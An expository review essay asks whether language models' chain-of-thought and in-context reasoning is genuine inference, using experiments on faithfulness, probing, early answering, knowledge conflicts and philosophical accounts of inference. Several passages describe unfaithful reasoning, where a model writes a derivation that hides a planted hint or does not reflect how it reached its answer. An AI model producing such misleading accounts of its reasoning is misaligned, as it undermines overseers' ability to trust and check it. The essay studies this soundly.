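# Is chain-of-thought or in-context reasoning evidence of genuine inference in language models, and how can it be tested?

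## What counts as inference, and what a chain of thought is

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a very large body of writing. It can answer questions, write programs and solve mathematics problems. When a problem takes several steps, most current models write the steps out before giving an answer. They can also work from facts that a user supplies and that are absent from the training data. Both abilities look like inference, in the ordinary sense of drawing a conclusion from premises, but researchers disagree about whether they are. A model trained on much of the public internet may have been trained on the same problem, or thousands like it. It may also have learned the form of a worked solution without its answers depending on the steps it writes.

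### From context to next token

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far, all of which it can read when it produces the next token. Its stored knowledge is what it learned in training, and is held in its weights, the numbers that training adjusted and that stay fixed while people use the model. Much of the work on this question consists of separating stored knowledge from what the context supplies.

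A forward pass is one run of the network, and it yields one token. The network first turns each token of the context into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention lets every position draw information from earlier positions. For example, when a prompt asks for the value of "da", attention can bring in what the network computed where the prompt defined "da". A second operation then transforms the list at each position separately. The numbers at each layer and position are called activations. After the last layer, the network converts the activations at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the context and starts the next forward pass.

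The network has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same number of successive operations before each token, however hard the question. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this is partly why models of the time struggled with long addition and with predicting a program's output. Written tokens offer a way around this limit. Once a model has written "da = 81", the number is part of the input, and later forward passes can start from it. Later passes can also attend to the activations at those positions, so a written token can carry information that its text does not show.

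### What a chain of thought is

A chain of thought is text, in the form of reasoning steps, that a model writes between a question and its final answer. Nye and colleagues called their version a scratchpad. They trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits, some with a scratchpad that put every carry on its own line, and tested them on nine- and ten-digit sums. Models without the scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, and models with it did better the larger they were. On polynomials, with four examples in the prompt, a model of 137 billion parameters (weights) was right 20.1% of the time with a scratchpad and 8.8% without. But after training on only 374 human-written Python tasks, models predicted a program's output less accurately with a scratchpad (5%) than without (10%).

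In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write out worked steps without that training. They put eight worked examples into the prompt, and a large enough model imitated the format on new problems. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after an example that gave only the answer, but after an example with worked steps it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The method more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Models well below 100 billion parameters gained nothing and wrote fluent but illogical steps. In the same year, Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction "Let's think step by step", without any examples, could also produce a chain of thought.

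Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was "actually" reasoning, and a higher score cannot settle the question. One reason, given by Wang (2026) in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, is that a prompt asking for steps changes both the visible text and the amount of computation. Either change could explain the gain, and so could intermediate results in the activations that appear only partly in the text.

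Since late 2024, developers have routinely trained models to write long chains of thought, and these are called reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced one of them, o1. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI described the training only in outline, as reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. The company also withheld the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead.

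DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the procedure in detail. For each question the training program samples 16 complete responses from the model. It rewards a response for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between designated markers. It then scores each response against its group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that four of the 16 answers are right and that all 16 responses keep to the format. Each right response then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The score applies to the whole response, so a sound step and an irrelevant remark in the same successful response get the same score. The reward doesn't depend on whether the steps are correct or whether they led to the answer. DeepSeek chose this design to avoid tying the model to human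 ways of solving problems. During this training, an experimental model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, and its responses grew steadily longer.

DeepSeek gave the released model, R1, further training that included a reward for keeping the chain in one language. The reward made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance. So some features of R1's chains are there to help the reader.

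### Recall, shortcut and inference

A small problem will serve as the running example:

ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79?

The value of da is 102 − 21 = 81, and the answer is 243 − 79 = 164. If ab is 60, da becomes 99 and the answer becomes 218. Since "da" means nothing outside the prompt, there is no fact about it to retrieve. The problem resembles a task in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which gives nonsense names two-digit values and defines further names as linear functions of them. That task also includes variables that don't affect the answer, to prevent a model from relying only on the most recent numbers.

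Recall is producing an answer from stored knowledge without working it out from the context. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quiz question that asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing from a lack of evidence. Someone who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" cannot derive it, so the question tests little besides memory. A shortcut reaches the right answer without the inference the task was meant to require. Inference, as a working definition, is reaching the answer by combining the given premises through the intermediate results that connect them. It can include recalling small facts along the way, such as 3 × 80 = 240.

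Suppose a model answers 164 to the original problem. Several processes could produce that answer, but they would give different answers if the numbers changed.

| Process | ab = 51 | ab = 60 | ab = 60, and 30 in place of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of a stored answer | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| Shortcut: copying "164" from a hint left in the prompt | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| Shortcut: a learned formula, 6ab − 142 | 164 | 218 | 218 |
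| Inference | 164 | 218 | 191 |

The formula in the third row is the expanded form of 3(2ab − 21) − 79. A model that had seen many problems with these same constants could have learned the formula whole. The formula gives the right answer for every value of ab without computing da. A model that expanded the brackets afresh for each new problem would be a harder case, since that is also inference, but by different steps from those in the problem.

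Three conditions follow, which together are the working test of inference. Premise dependence means the answer changes as it should when the given facts change. The table shows why this has to hold for every premise, not just the obvious one. Intermediate use means that in a multi-step problem the model represents the intermediate results and its answer depends on them. If an experimenter could change the model's internal value for da from 99 to 100, the answer should change from 218 to 221. Generality means the same process works on new problems of the same form, such as one with the names "qf" and "lu" and all the numbers changed.

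Philosophers have stricter definitions of inference, and Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the search has found so far. The running example would not qualify as reasoning under their definition because its sequence of operations is fixed. An advantage of the weaker conditions is that many existing experiments are relevant to them.

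### Valid, used, or true to the process

A chain of thought can be judged in three separate ways, which arguments about reasoning models often confuse. It is valid if its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion, which is roughly the definition Nwadike and colleagues use. The answer causally depends on the chain if changing the content of the steps changes the answer. The chain is faithful to the degree that it describes the process that produced the answer.

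Any one of these properties can hold without the others. A model that has memorised the answer 164 might write out a flawless derivation because the format calls for one, but answer 164 whatever the derivation said. That chain is valid, but it is not faithful and does not affect the answer. If the prompt includes a note that a colleague got 170, the model might work backwards from the note, write that da = 83 and so 3da − 79 = 170, and then copy its answer from the last line. This derivation is false and hides where the number came from, but changing its last line would change the answer. Finally, a model that recalls the answer, and would have given it without writing anything, might write "this is a familiar problem and the answer is 164". That chain is faithful, but it derives nothing and does not affect the answer.

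Evidence for one property does not establish the others. Wei and colleagues assessed validity when they read 50 chains that ended in correct answers and found 48 logically and mathematically sound. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, describe a case where a valid step had no effect. They altered numbers earlier in the chain but left intact a correct passage in which the model checked its own work, and the model still gave a wrong answer.

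The experiments also differ in whether they test faithfulness or dependence. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, explains two of the best known. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness by planting hints in prompts, picking out the questions where the hint changed the model's answer, and checking whether the chain mentioned it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested dependence by cutting chains short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. Amii treats both as evidence on faithfulness, as do many researchers. Using a dependence test this way is reasonable but can mislead. A model might work out 81 and then 164 in its activations, using the same steps it then writes down. Its answer would stay the same however the text was edited, even though the text accurately described how the model reached it.

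### Tools for examining the process

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information, such as the value of da, from the activations at a given layer and position. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, trained probes on 10,000 short problems with variables and tested them on 2,000 others. On one kind of two-step problem, with the model Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe read the final answer correctly 17.9% of the time before the chain of thought began and 97.4% once it was under way. Low probe accuracy is only limited evidence that the information is absent, since *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) found that a probe read a number with 59% accuracy at a position where another method read it perfectly.

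The logit lens, which needs no training, turns activations from a middle layer into token scores using the conversion that the network normally applies only after its last layer. If "81" scores high in a middle layer before it appears in any text, the network has probably formed the intermediate value.

Activation patching tests whether such a value affects the answer. An experimenter runs the model once with ab = 51 and once with ab = 60, copies activations at a chosen layer and position from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes from 164 to 218. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) applies this kind of intervention to chains of thought for GSM8K problems, varying the token and layer to find which activations are enough to recover the correct answer.

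In early answering, the experimenter cuts a chain of thought short and makes the model answer at once. Zhao and colleagues do this by adding the words "The final result is". If the model already answers 164 before the chain reaches da = 81, the rest of the chain may be post-hoc reasoning, written after the model's answer was in effect fixed. The test uses only text, so outsiders can run it even when a company keeps the model's activations private, as long as they can supply part of the chain.

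## Competing accounts of what language models do when they reason

Part of the disagreement about language models is over what the word "inference" requires. Experiments won't end this part, because a philosopher could still deny that a model infers anything even if it met all three conditions of the working test. The rest is over what happens between the prompt and the answer, where the competing accounts make different predictions.

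### What "genuine" inference could require

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, argues that a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition. Suppose someone recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. For Boghossian, this is an inference only if her earlier thoughts do more than cause the last one. In a habitually depressed man, the thought "I am having so much fun" might regularly cause the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. Boghossian argues that the man would not be inferring, because he doesn't take his enjoyment to support the thought about suffering.

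It is hard to say what this taking consists of. If it is a further belief that the premises support the conclusion, it looks like one more premise, and Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that adding such premises leads to an infinite regress. In his dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but not the conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept also that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The tortoise agrees, but asks why he should draw the conclusion from this longer list. Achilles has to add another statement of the same kind, then another, without end.

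Boghossian considered saying instead that the thinker follows a rule of inference. But a thinker who consults a rule must infer what it requires in the case at hand, which starts a regress. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, came to believe that the regress can be solved because people grasp the most basic steps by intuition, without inferring that they are valid. He adds that a general attitude can control behaviour without further inference, as when a tennis player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left.

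In the same essay he argues that machines don't make inferences in the sense that matters to the theory of knowledge. Inference in that sense, he says, is something for which we can hold the reasoner responsible, and we hold a machine's designers or users responsible, not the machine. He allows that transitions sensitive to the content of representations may explain what people are tempted to call inference in machines. He openly stipulates which notion of inference interests him, so his conclusion doesn't depend on what machines do.

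Several philosophers reject the taking condition for people too. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that processes below the level of the person could not satisfy it, and concludes that philosophers should drop it. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily gain by inference.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, offer a less demanding account. In their view, the core of inference is a transition between thoughts with a sentence-like structure that follows a logical rule built into the mind, whether or not the person is aware of it. They cite an experiment in which people read a statement of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds. The letter p then appeared for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, and this made q easier to process. When q appeared instead, p became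 no easier to process, although everyone had just read both letters. A mere association between p and q should have worked in both directions.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also separate inference from association by how each can change. Someone who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. An association doesn't respond to evidence like that, and weakens only when the two things repeatedly occur without each other. Not every rule counts as logical, either. A system with a built-in step from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" follows a rule, but the rule applies only to rain and streets. The learned formula 6ab − 142 in the running example is similarly narrow, since it works for only one set of constants.

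Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, set out the same contrast in terms that apply more easily to networks. A content-specific process links particular inputs to particular outputs, as when a model continues "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", while other processes apply the same procedure regardless of content. The survey also covers accounts of inference designed for animals, which require flexible procedures that respond to structure, but not sentence-like representations or logical rules. Millière and Buckner consider the case for language models tenuous if inference needs a person with attitudes, but on the less demanding accounts they find growing evidence that models can meet the requirement "in principle, if not in practice".

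An experiment could test only part of the taking condition. A researcher might find an internal state that tracks whether a conclusion follows, remove it, and see whether the model stops drawing such conclusions. That would identify a cause with the right content, but it would not show that the model is a thinker or can be held responsible for its conclusions. Asking the model for its reasons wouldn't help much either. Boghossian says that even when people name a reason for a belief afterwards, this is only evidence that it was their reason, because a reason must have helped to cause the belief.

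The less demanding accounts are much easier to test. Responsiveness to evidence is close to premise dependence, and a procedure that ignores content should pass a test of generality. It is harder to establish whether the process also has the sentence-like format that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require. Millière and Buckner leave that question open even for a small network in which researchers have traced a general mechanism.

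### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that reasoning models work through problems step by step. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), he offered the working hypothesis that they perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Training exposes a model to huge numbers of worked solutions, and on this hypothesis the tokens it writes before its answer make a suitable continuation more likely. He compares this to a person mumbling words to jog their memory, where the choice of words barely matters. The model would need no general procedure, only enough examples of what steps look like to assemble a plausible result.

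Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, put part of the idea more formally. For a task T, there may be some extra text, PA (for "prompt augmentation"), that raises the model's chance of success:

P(the model solves T, given T + PA) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

Training a reasoning model then amounts to teaching it to produce a good PA for each task. In the running example, the PA could be "da = 102 − 21 = 81", or even text that makes no sense to a reader, as long as it makes 164 more likely. The group describes this as speculative.

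Their main evidence comes from training models on incorrect steps. In one study, they broke question-answering problems into sub-problems so they could check each step. They then trained Llama and Qwen models on correct answers, preceded by correct steps for some models and incorrect steps for others. The models trained on incorrect steps did better on the final answers. Those trained on correct steps often wrote incorrect ones and still reached the right answer. They report a similar pattern for small networks trained to find paths through mazes.

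These results show that reasoning steps can be useful in training even when they are wrong, but not that an ordinary reasoning model ignores its steps. A model trained on wrong steps followed by right answers learns to reach the answer in some other way. The experiments that altered the steps of normally trained models are more relevant to whether ordinary models use their steps.

Kambhampati and colleagues also dispute two observations that others have read as signs of thought. DeepSeek reported that its model wrote "aha" and changed course. Kambhampati's group reply that the forward passes before and after "aha" differ only by one extra token in the context. This leaves out the activations at that token's position, but they are right that the word alone is not evidence of a sudden insight. DeepSeek also treated the growing length of responses during training as a sign of better reasoning.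 The group argue that dividing the final reward equally among a response's tokens favours long responses whether or not the reasoning improves.

Their position is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They object to reading the tokens as a guide to how the model reached its answer, but they do not object to research on how the tokens help the model. They accept that some passages may make sense as reasoning, but they think this may be accidental and worry about how such passages affect users. In one of their studies, people who saw a model's reasoning or a summary of it were more likely to accept incorrect answers than people who saw only the answer.

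Unreliable written steps also don't show that the model retrieved its answer. If the steps don't describe how the model got from 51 to 164, it may have retrieved something similar, or it may have computed 81 in its activations without reporting it properly. Kambhampati's retrieval hypothesis needs separate evidence, mainly evidence that performance falls as problems become less like those in the training data.

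### The statistical view

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, starts from the mathematical definition of a language model as a function that takes a context and gives a probability for each possible next token. Because the context has a maximum length and nothing before it affects the next token, Højer describes the model as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Training adjusts the function to match the training text. Where that text follows logical patterns, the model's output tends to follow them too, but neither the training nor the design of the network enforces them. Højer concludes that such output reflects statistical regularities, with no guarantee of logical consistency, and that "reasoning" is the wrong word for it.

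Two measures make the claim testable. For the first, take a change t that leaves the logic of a prompt intact, such as new names for the variables. The model's predictions should hardly move:

V(κ(·|x), κ(·|t(x))) ≤ ε

V is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens. Suppose a model gives 164 a probability of 0.9 and 170 a probability of 0.1, treating each number as one token. Renaming the variables changes these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. V is then 0.2, so ε must be at least 0.2. For the other measure, δ, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ whenever y follows from x by a given rule of inference. Here δ can't be less than 0.3, because after the renaming the model gives the right answer, 164, a probability of only 0.7. For a perfectly consistent system, ε and δ would both be zero.

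The measures are useful because they would let different studies compare generality. Højer's conclusion is less convincing. A computer program that applies the rules of logic perfectly, within a finite memory, is also a Markov process, with every probability equal to 0 or 1. Knowing that a language model is a Markov process therefore doesn't tell us which rules it has learned. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the argument that because training rewarded a model for predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Later stages of training have other goals, and the goal that shaped a system doesn't describe how the system works.

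People more readily accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable, and Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which language models show the same bias. If imperfect consistency were enough to rule out reasoning in language models, it would rule it out in people too.

Højer would accept that language models perform inference in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample, which in machine learning usually amounts to prediction. In that sense, every output of a language model is an inference, including a memorised one.

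### Success on hard problems

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks the sceptics are relying on old evidence. He told Quanta Magazine that the results in Apple's 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that models' accuracy collapsed on certain puzzles, were wrong. He blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He pointed to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. He said the model reasoned as a human would, without software to check the proof.

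If a model produces a proof that mathematicians had failed to find, that is strong evidence against recall of a stored answer, because there was no known proof to store. It is weaker evidence against approximate retrieval, which allows for new combinations of familiar steps. But if retrieval can produce such a proof, supporters of that hypothesis need to say what it could not produce, or the hypothesis no longer makes predictions.

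Bubeck's evidence also doesn't show what role the written steps play. OpenAI published a summary of the model's chain of thought instead of the chain itself, and two human experts had rewritten that summary with the help of another model. Outsiders can check the proof, but they can't cut the chain short or alter a step to see what happens. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than why they can do it.

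Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that reasoning models are more accurate than ordinary language models, but says that the reasoning text they write isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside them, and that much of it can be removed without harm. Her own research found models solving analogy-like visual puzzles with superficial shortcuts, so she worries that they can be right for the wrong reasons. That matters much more when nobody can check the result than when someone can, as with a proof or a program.

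Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning. This criterion is close to the generality condition, and supporters of any of the accounts could agree to test it.

### Written steps, internal states or extra computation

Kambhampati and Højer mainly question whether language models reason at all. Researchers also disagree about where the computation that produces the answer takes place. Wang distinguishes three hypotheses about this, labelled H2, H1 and H0. His conclusion is one researcher's argument in a position paper, not a consensus.

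H2 is the view that the inference takes place in the written text. The network produces the steps, and better reasoning means better steps. Rothschild's *Language and Thought* (2024) gives a philosophical argument that favours this view. He observes that the only AI systems able to draw sensible conclusions across many subjects are those trained extensively on natural language, and he attributes this to language being compact. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and *War and Peace* about 3. He argues that because language leaves out most details and keeps the facts people care about, it reduces the number of possibilities to consider when making an inference. In a May 2026 note, he wrote that the arrival of reasoning models supports his conclusions.

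Rothschild's argument about language as a medium of thought doesn't require the thinking to be written down. His example is a 2024 chatbot answering a question about a roll of toilet paper on an uneven table. The network could have learned from language and then reasoned internally.

Wang finds the best evidence for H2 in systems that have to compute the answer from the text. In some of them, a language model translates a problem into logical formulas and a separate program computes the answer from the formulas, so changing the formulas changes the answer by design. This evidence supports H2 only for systems built that way. To test H2 for an ordinary chain of thought, an experimenter would have to change the meaning of a step while holding the amount of computation fixed, and Wang says that most studies haven't done this.

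According to H1, a model reasons in its internal states, and the text only partly reports that reasoning. Wang favours H1 as the default. He cites studies in which researchers predicted from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct before the text had fully stated it. In other studies, researchers strengthened a few internal features and made the model more accurate without prompting it for a chain of thought. The usual training does not force the text to report these states. William Merrill, who co-wrote a 2024 study of filler tokens, told Quanta that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense".

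H1 has weaknesses too. Wang acknowledges that information a probe can read may play no part in producing the answer, and that many interventions on internal states didn't hold the amount of computation constant. An internal process also may not be inference, because if Kambhampati is right that models do approximate retrieval, that retrieval happens in the activations too.

According to H0, most of the gain comes from extra computation, in whatever form. This is plausible because a forward pass has fixed depth. The most direct support comes from the filler-token study, in which meaningless tokens preserved much of the benefit on some tasks. Wang presents H0 as a null hypothesis, an explanation to rule out before accepting a more specific one. He objects mainly that it can't explain why particular internal states matter more than others. He also points out that almost any improvement can be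 attributed to "more computation" after the fact.

H0 is compatible with either of its rivals. More computation might help because it gives the internal states more steps to develop, or because it lets the model write out more steps.

### A mixture that varies with the task

Wang's own experiments gave mixed results. He compared methods that improve the written steps, methods that intervene on internal states, and methods that spend more computation, such as sampling several answers, giving each the same total budget. He tested them on three models and sorted the tasks beforehand by which hypothesis he expected the results to support.

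On GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of GSM8K, the internal methods did best by 1.9 percentage points. Methods based on the text led by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several documents. More computation led by 3.4 points on competition mathematics. No approach was clearly best on a set of programming tasks. He found the same pattern on artificial problems he had built to fit each hypothesis.

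He also damaged the internal states that seemed to carry intermediate results. This lowered scores by 8.6 points more than a comparable sham intervention on GSM8K-Platinum, and by 5.0 points more on HotpotQA. On GSM8K-Platinum, corrupting the text while preserving those states did less harm than damaging the states while preserving the text. On HotpotQA, it did more harm.

The results fit his predictions closely, but the margins between methods are small. On HotpotQA, he also set up the task so that success depended on a written plan, which made the text likely to do best. And the method that raises accuracy most efficiently may not act on the process a model uses without intervention. The damage to internal states is better evidence about that process.

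Other evidence also makes a mixture of reasoning and retrieval plausible. Millière and Buckner describe research that found that language models can form a general circuit (a part of the network that carries out a particular task) for syllogisms, and that stored knowledge can override this circuit when the conclusion is false. The same model would then appear to reason on some problems and retrieve answers on others of the same form, depending on what the problems were about.

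### What each account predicts

The table applies each account to the running example. The answer there is 164, but it would be 218 if ab were 60, or 167 if da were 82. Wang states the main predictions about text, internal states and computation, and the other predictions follow from the arguments above.

| Account | The premise becomes ab = 60 | The written step becomes da = 82 | The internal value of da becomes 82 | The number of tokens changes |
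|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate retrieval | 218 on familiar kinds of problem, with more errors as they become unfamiliar | Little effect if the text still resembles the training data | No reliable change to 167 | What matters is which tokens prompt the answer, not how many there are |
| Statistical view | 218 is likely, but less so after irrelevant changes such as new names | Whichever answer the training data make more likely | No definite prediction | Longer chains improve accuracy, without guaranteeing consistency |
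| Written text carries the inference | 218, if the steps use the new value | 167 | Little effect unless the text changes too | Filler of the same length recovers little of the gain |
| Internal states carry the inference | 218, by way of a new internal value for da | Often still 164 | 167 | More tokens help when they give the internal process more room |
| Extra computation | No definite prediction | Still 164, if the length is the same | No particular state has a special effect | Accuracy follows the amount of computation, even with filler |
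| Mixture | 218, unless a strong memory competes with the premise | 167 where the task depends on the text, otherwise often 164 | 167 where the model works out da internally | A large effect on tasks that need a long search, smaller on others |

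## Whether an answer comes from the prompt or from memory

The running example suits a test of premise dependence because no training document gives the value of "da". Many other questions can be answered from training data alone. If a user pastes in an article about the Eiffel Tower and asks which city the tower is in, the model could answer "Paris" whether or not it used the article. Researchers therefore alter the prompt so that relying on it would give a different answer from relying on memory.

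### Prompts that contradict stored knowledge

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created such conflicts automatically. They started with questions that each came with a passage containing the answer. If the answer was a name, date or number, their software replaced every mention of it in the passage with another item of the same type. One question was whom the United States fought in the First World War. In the altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still answered "Germany".

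They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. Their memorisation ratio compares how often the model then gave the original answer and how often it gave the substitute:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

A model that gave the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times would have a ratio of 20/70, or about 29%. Longpre and colleagues tested T5 language models that they had trained to answer questions from a passage. The models trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rarely gave the substitute in more than half of their answers. On questions seen in training, their ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

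The ratio also depended heavily on the training passages. It was higher when they often lacked the answer, presumably because the model had learned that passages were often unhelpful. When the researchers added altered passages to the training set, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two sets of questions for a model trained with several passages per question. So a high ratio doesn't mean that a model can't use a passage.

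A low ratio can also mislead. A model that never learned the original answer can't return it, so its ratio will be low however badly it uses the passage, a problem that *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) discusses. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code generation, deals with this by first asking each question without context. The researchers then write a prompt that contradicts the model's answer, ask again, and record whether the reply matches the model's earlier answer, the prompt's answer or neither. Replies that match neither matter because the ratio leaves them out. When Longpre and colleagues read 40 such replies, almost half gave an answer that wasn't in the passage.

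Swapping one name can also make a passage read oddly. Human graders found 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. In *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) instead used a language model to write new paragraphs supporting false claims, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They called the collection Fakepedia. In its harder version, the paragraph only implies the false claim through another one. For example, if London is the capital of France, and Tunis is in the same country as London, then Tunis is in France.

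Each model had to choose between the true answer and the one that followed from the paragraph, so random guessing would match the paragraph half the time. The table shows the share of answers that followed the paragraph, with and without an instruction to rely only on the paragraph.

| Model | One step, with instruction | One step, without | Two steps, with instruction | Two steps, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
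| Mistral 7B | 92% | 90% | 60% | 49% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 84% | 70% | 82% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B | 90% | 73% | 71% | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 1% | 50% | 5% |

GPT-4 Turbo was probably the most capable model of the five, and without the instruction it followed the paragraph only 1% of the time. Stored knowledge alone would produce about the same score, so we can't tell from the score whether the model ignored the paragraph or considered and rejected it. A person who read that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might also keep answering "Paris". Conflict tests therefore measure how a model weighs two sources, but are a poor measure of whether it can draw a conclusion from either.

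Results since then have varied with the details of the conflict between prompt and memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) collects several. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed the context 96% of the time when the contradicting text was fluent. Sun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5.2 tasks that called for stored knowledge, so following a contradictory prompt was a mistake. The model's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible contradiction. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that models were least likely to follow the context on facts that change over time or that people dispute. This is a problem for changeable facts, because an up-to-date document should matter most for them. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted the models' resistance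 better than its popularity did.

### Invented names and facts

If a test uses invented names and facts, the model has no stored answer that could conflict with the prompt. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten versions of every article with invented names and new dates and numbers. They checked by web search that the invented names didn't exist. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if the original mentions 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, a new version might have 17, with 11 injured and six dead.

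MemoReason uses the same question for the real and the invented texts, and both versions need the same operations. Accuracy was also lower on invented material in an earlier benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2024), but that benchmark used different questions for the two kinds of text, so the invented set may have been harder.

Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models. On questions that required reasoning, and whose answers changed along with the names and numbers, all nine were 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points less accurate on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% over the whole benchmark. Familiar content helps, but the models keep most of their accuracy without it, and stored answers can't explain their correct replies about people who don't exist.

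They also checked the wrong answers for signs of recall. A model that answered from memory instead of the text should give the real-world fact when asked about the invented version. Such answers made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions, depending on the model. Direct recall was therefore rare among the failures, but memory could still interfere in ways this count would miss, such as by supplying a wrong intermediate fact.

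Some of the lost accuracy may arise because models find unfamiliar names harder to locate and reproduce, rather than because of any difficulty with reasoning. Scores also fell, by 1.9 to 9.3 points, on questions whose answers the text stated outright.

Accuracy fell as the share of invented names and numbers rose towards half, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced too. Tighidet and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the text and the model's stored knowledge. A half-altered document makes false claims about real people and places, so it conflicts with that knowledge much more than a completely invented document does.

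Writing out steps raised accuracy but did not remove the advantage of familiar content. Tighidet and colleagues compared two versions of the model OLMo 3, one of them trained to write a chain of thought. That version scored 15.0 points higher on the real texts and 12.6 points higher on the invented ones, which slightly widened the gap between real and invented texts. They also varied the effort setting for the chain of thought in another model, GPT-OSS-20B, and the gap remained at every setting.

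### Arguments with unbelievable conclusions

Stored knowledge can also affect a judgement about whether a conclusion follows from its premises, even though the answer does not depend on whether the conclusion is true. Psychologists have long tested this in people with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. *Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (2023) includes a syllogism that concludes that some humans are tomatoes, from the premises that some animals are human beings and that all animals are tomatoes. The conclusion is absurd, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were.

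The reverse case is an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. Suppose all students read, and some people who read also write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, since the essay writers might all be non-students. In a 1983 study by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

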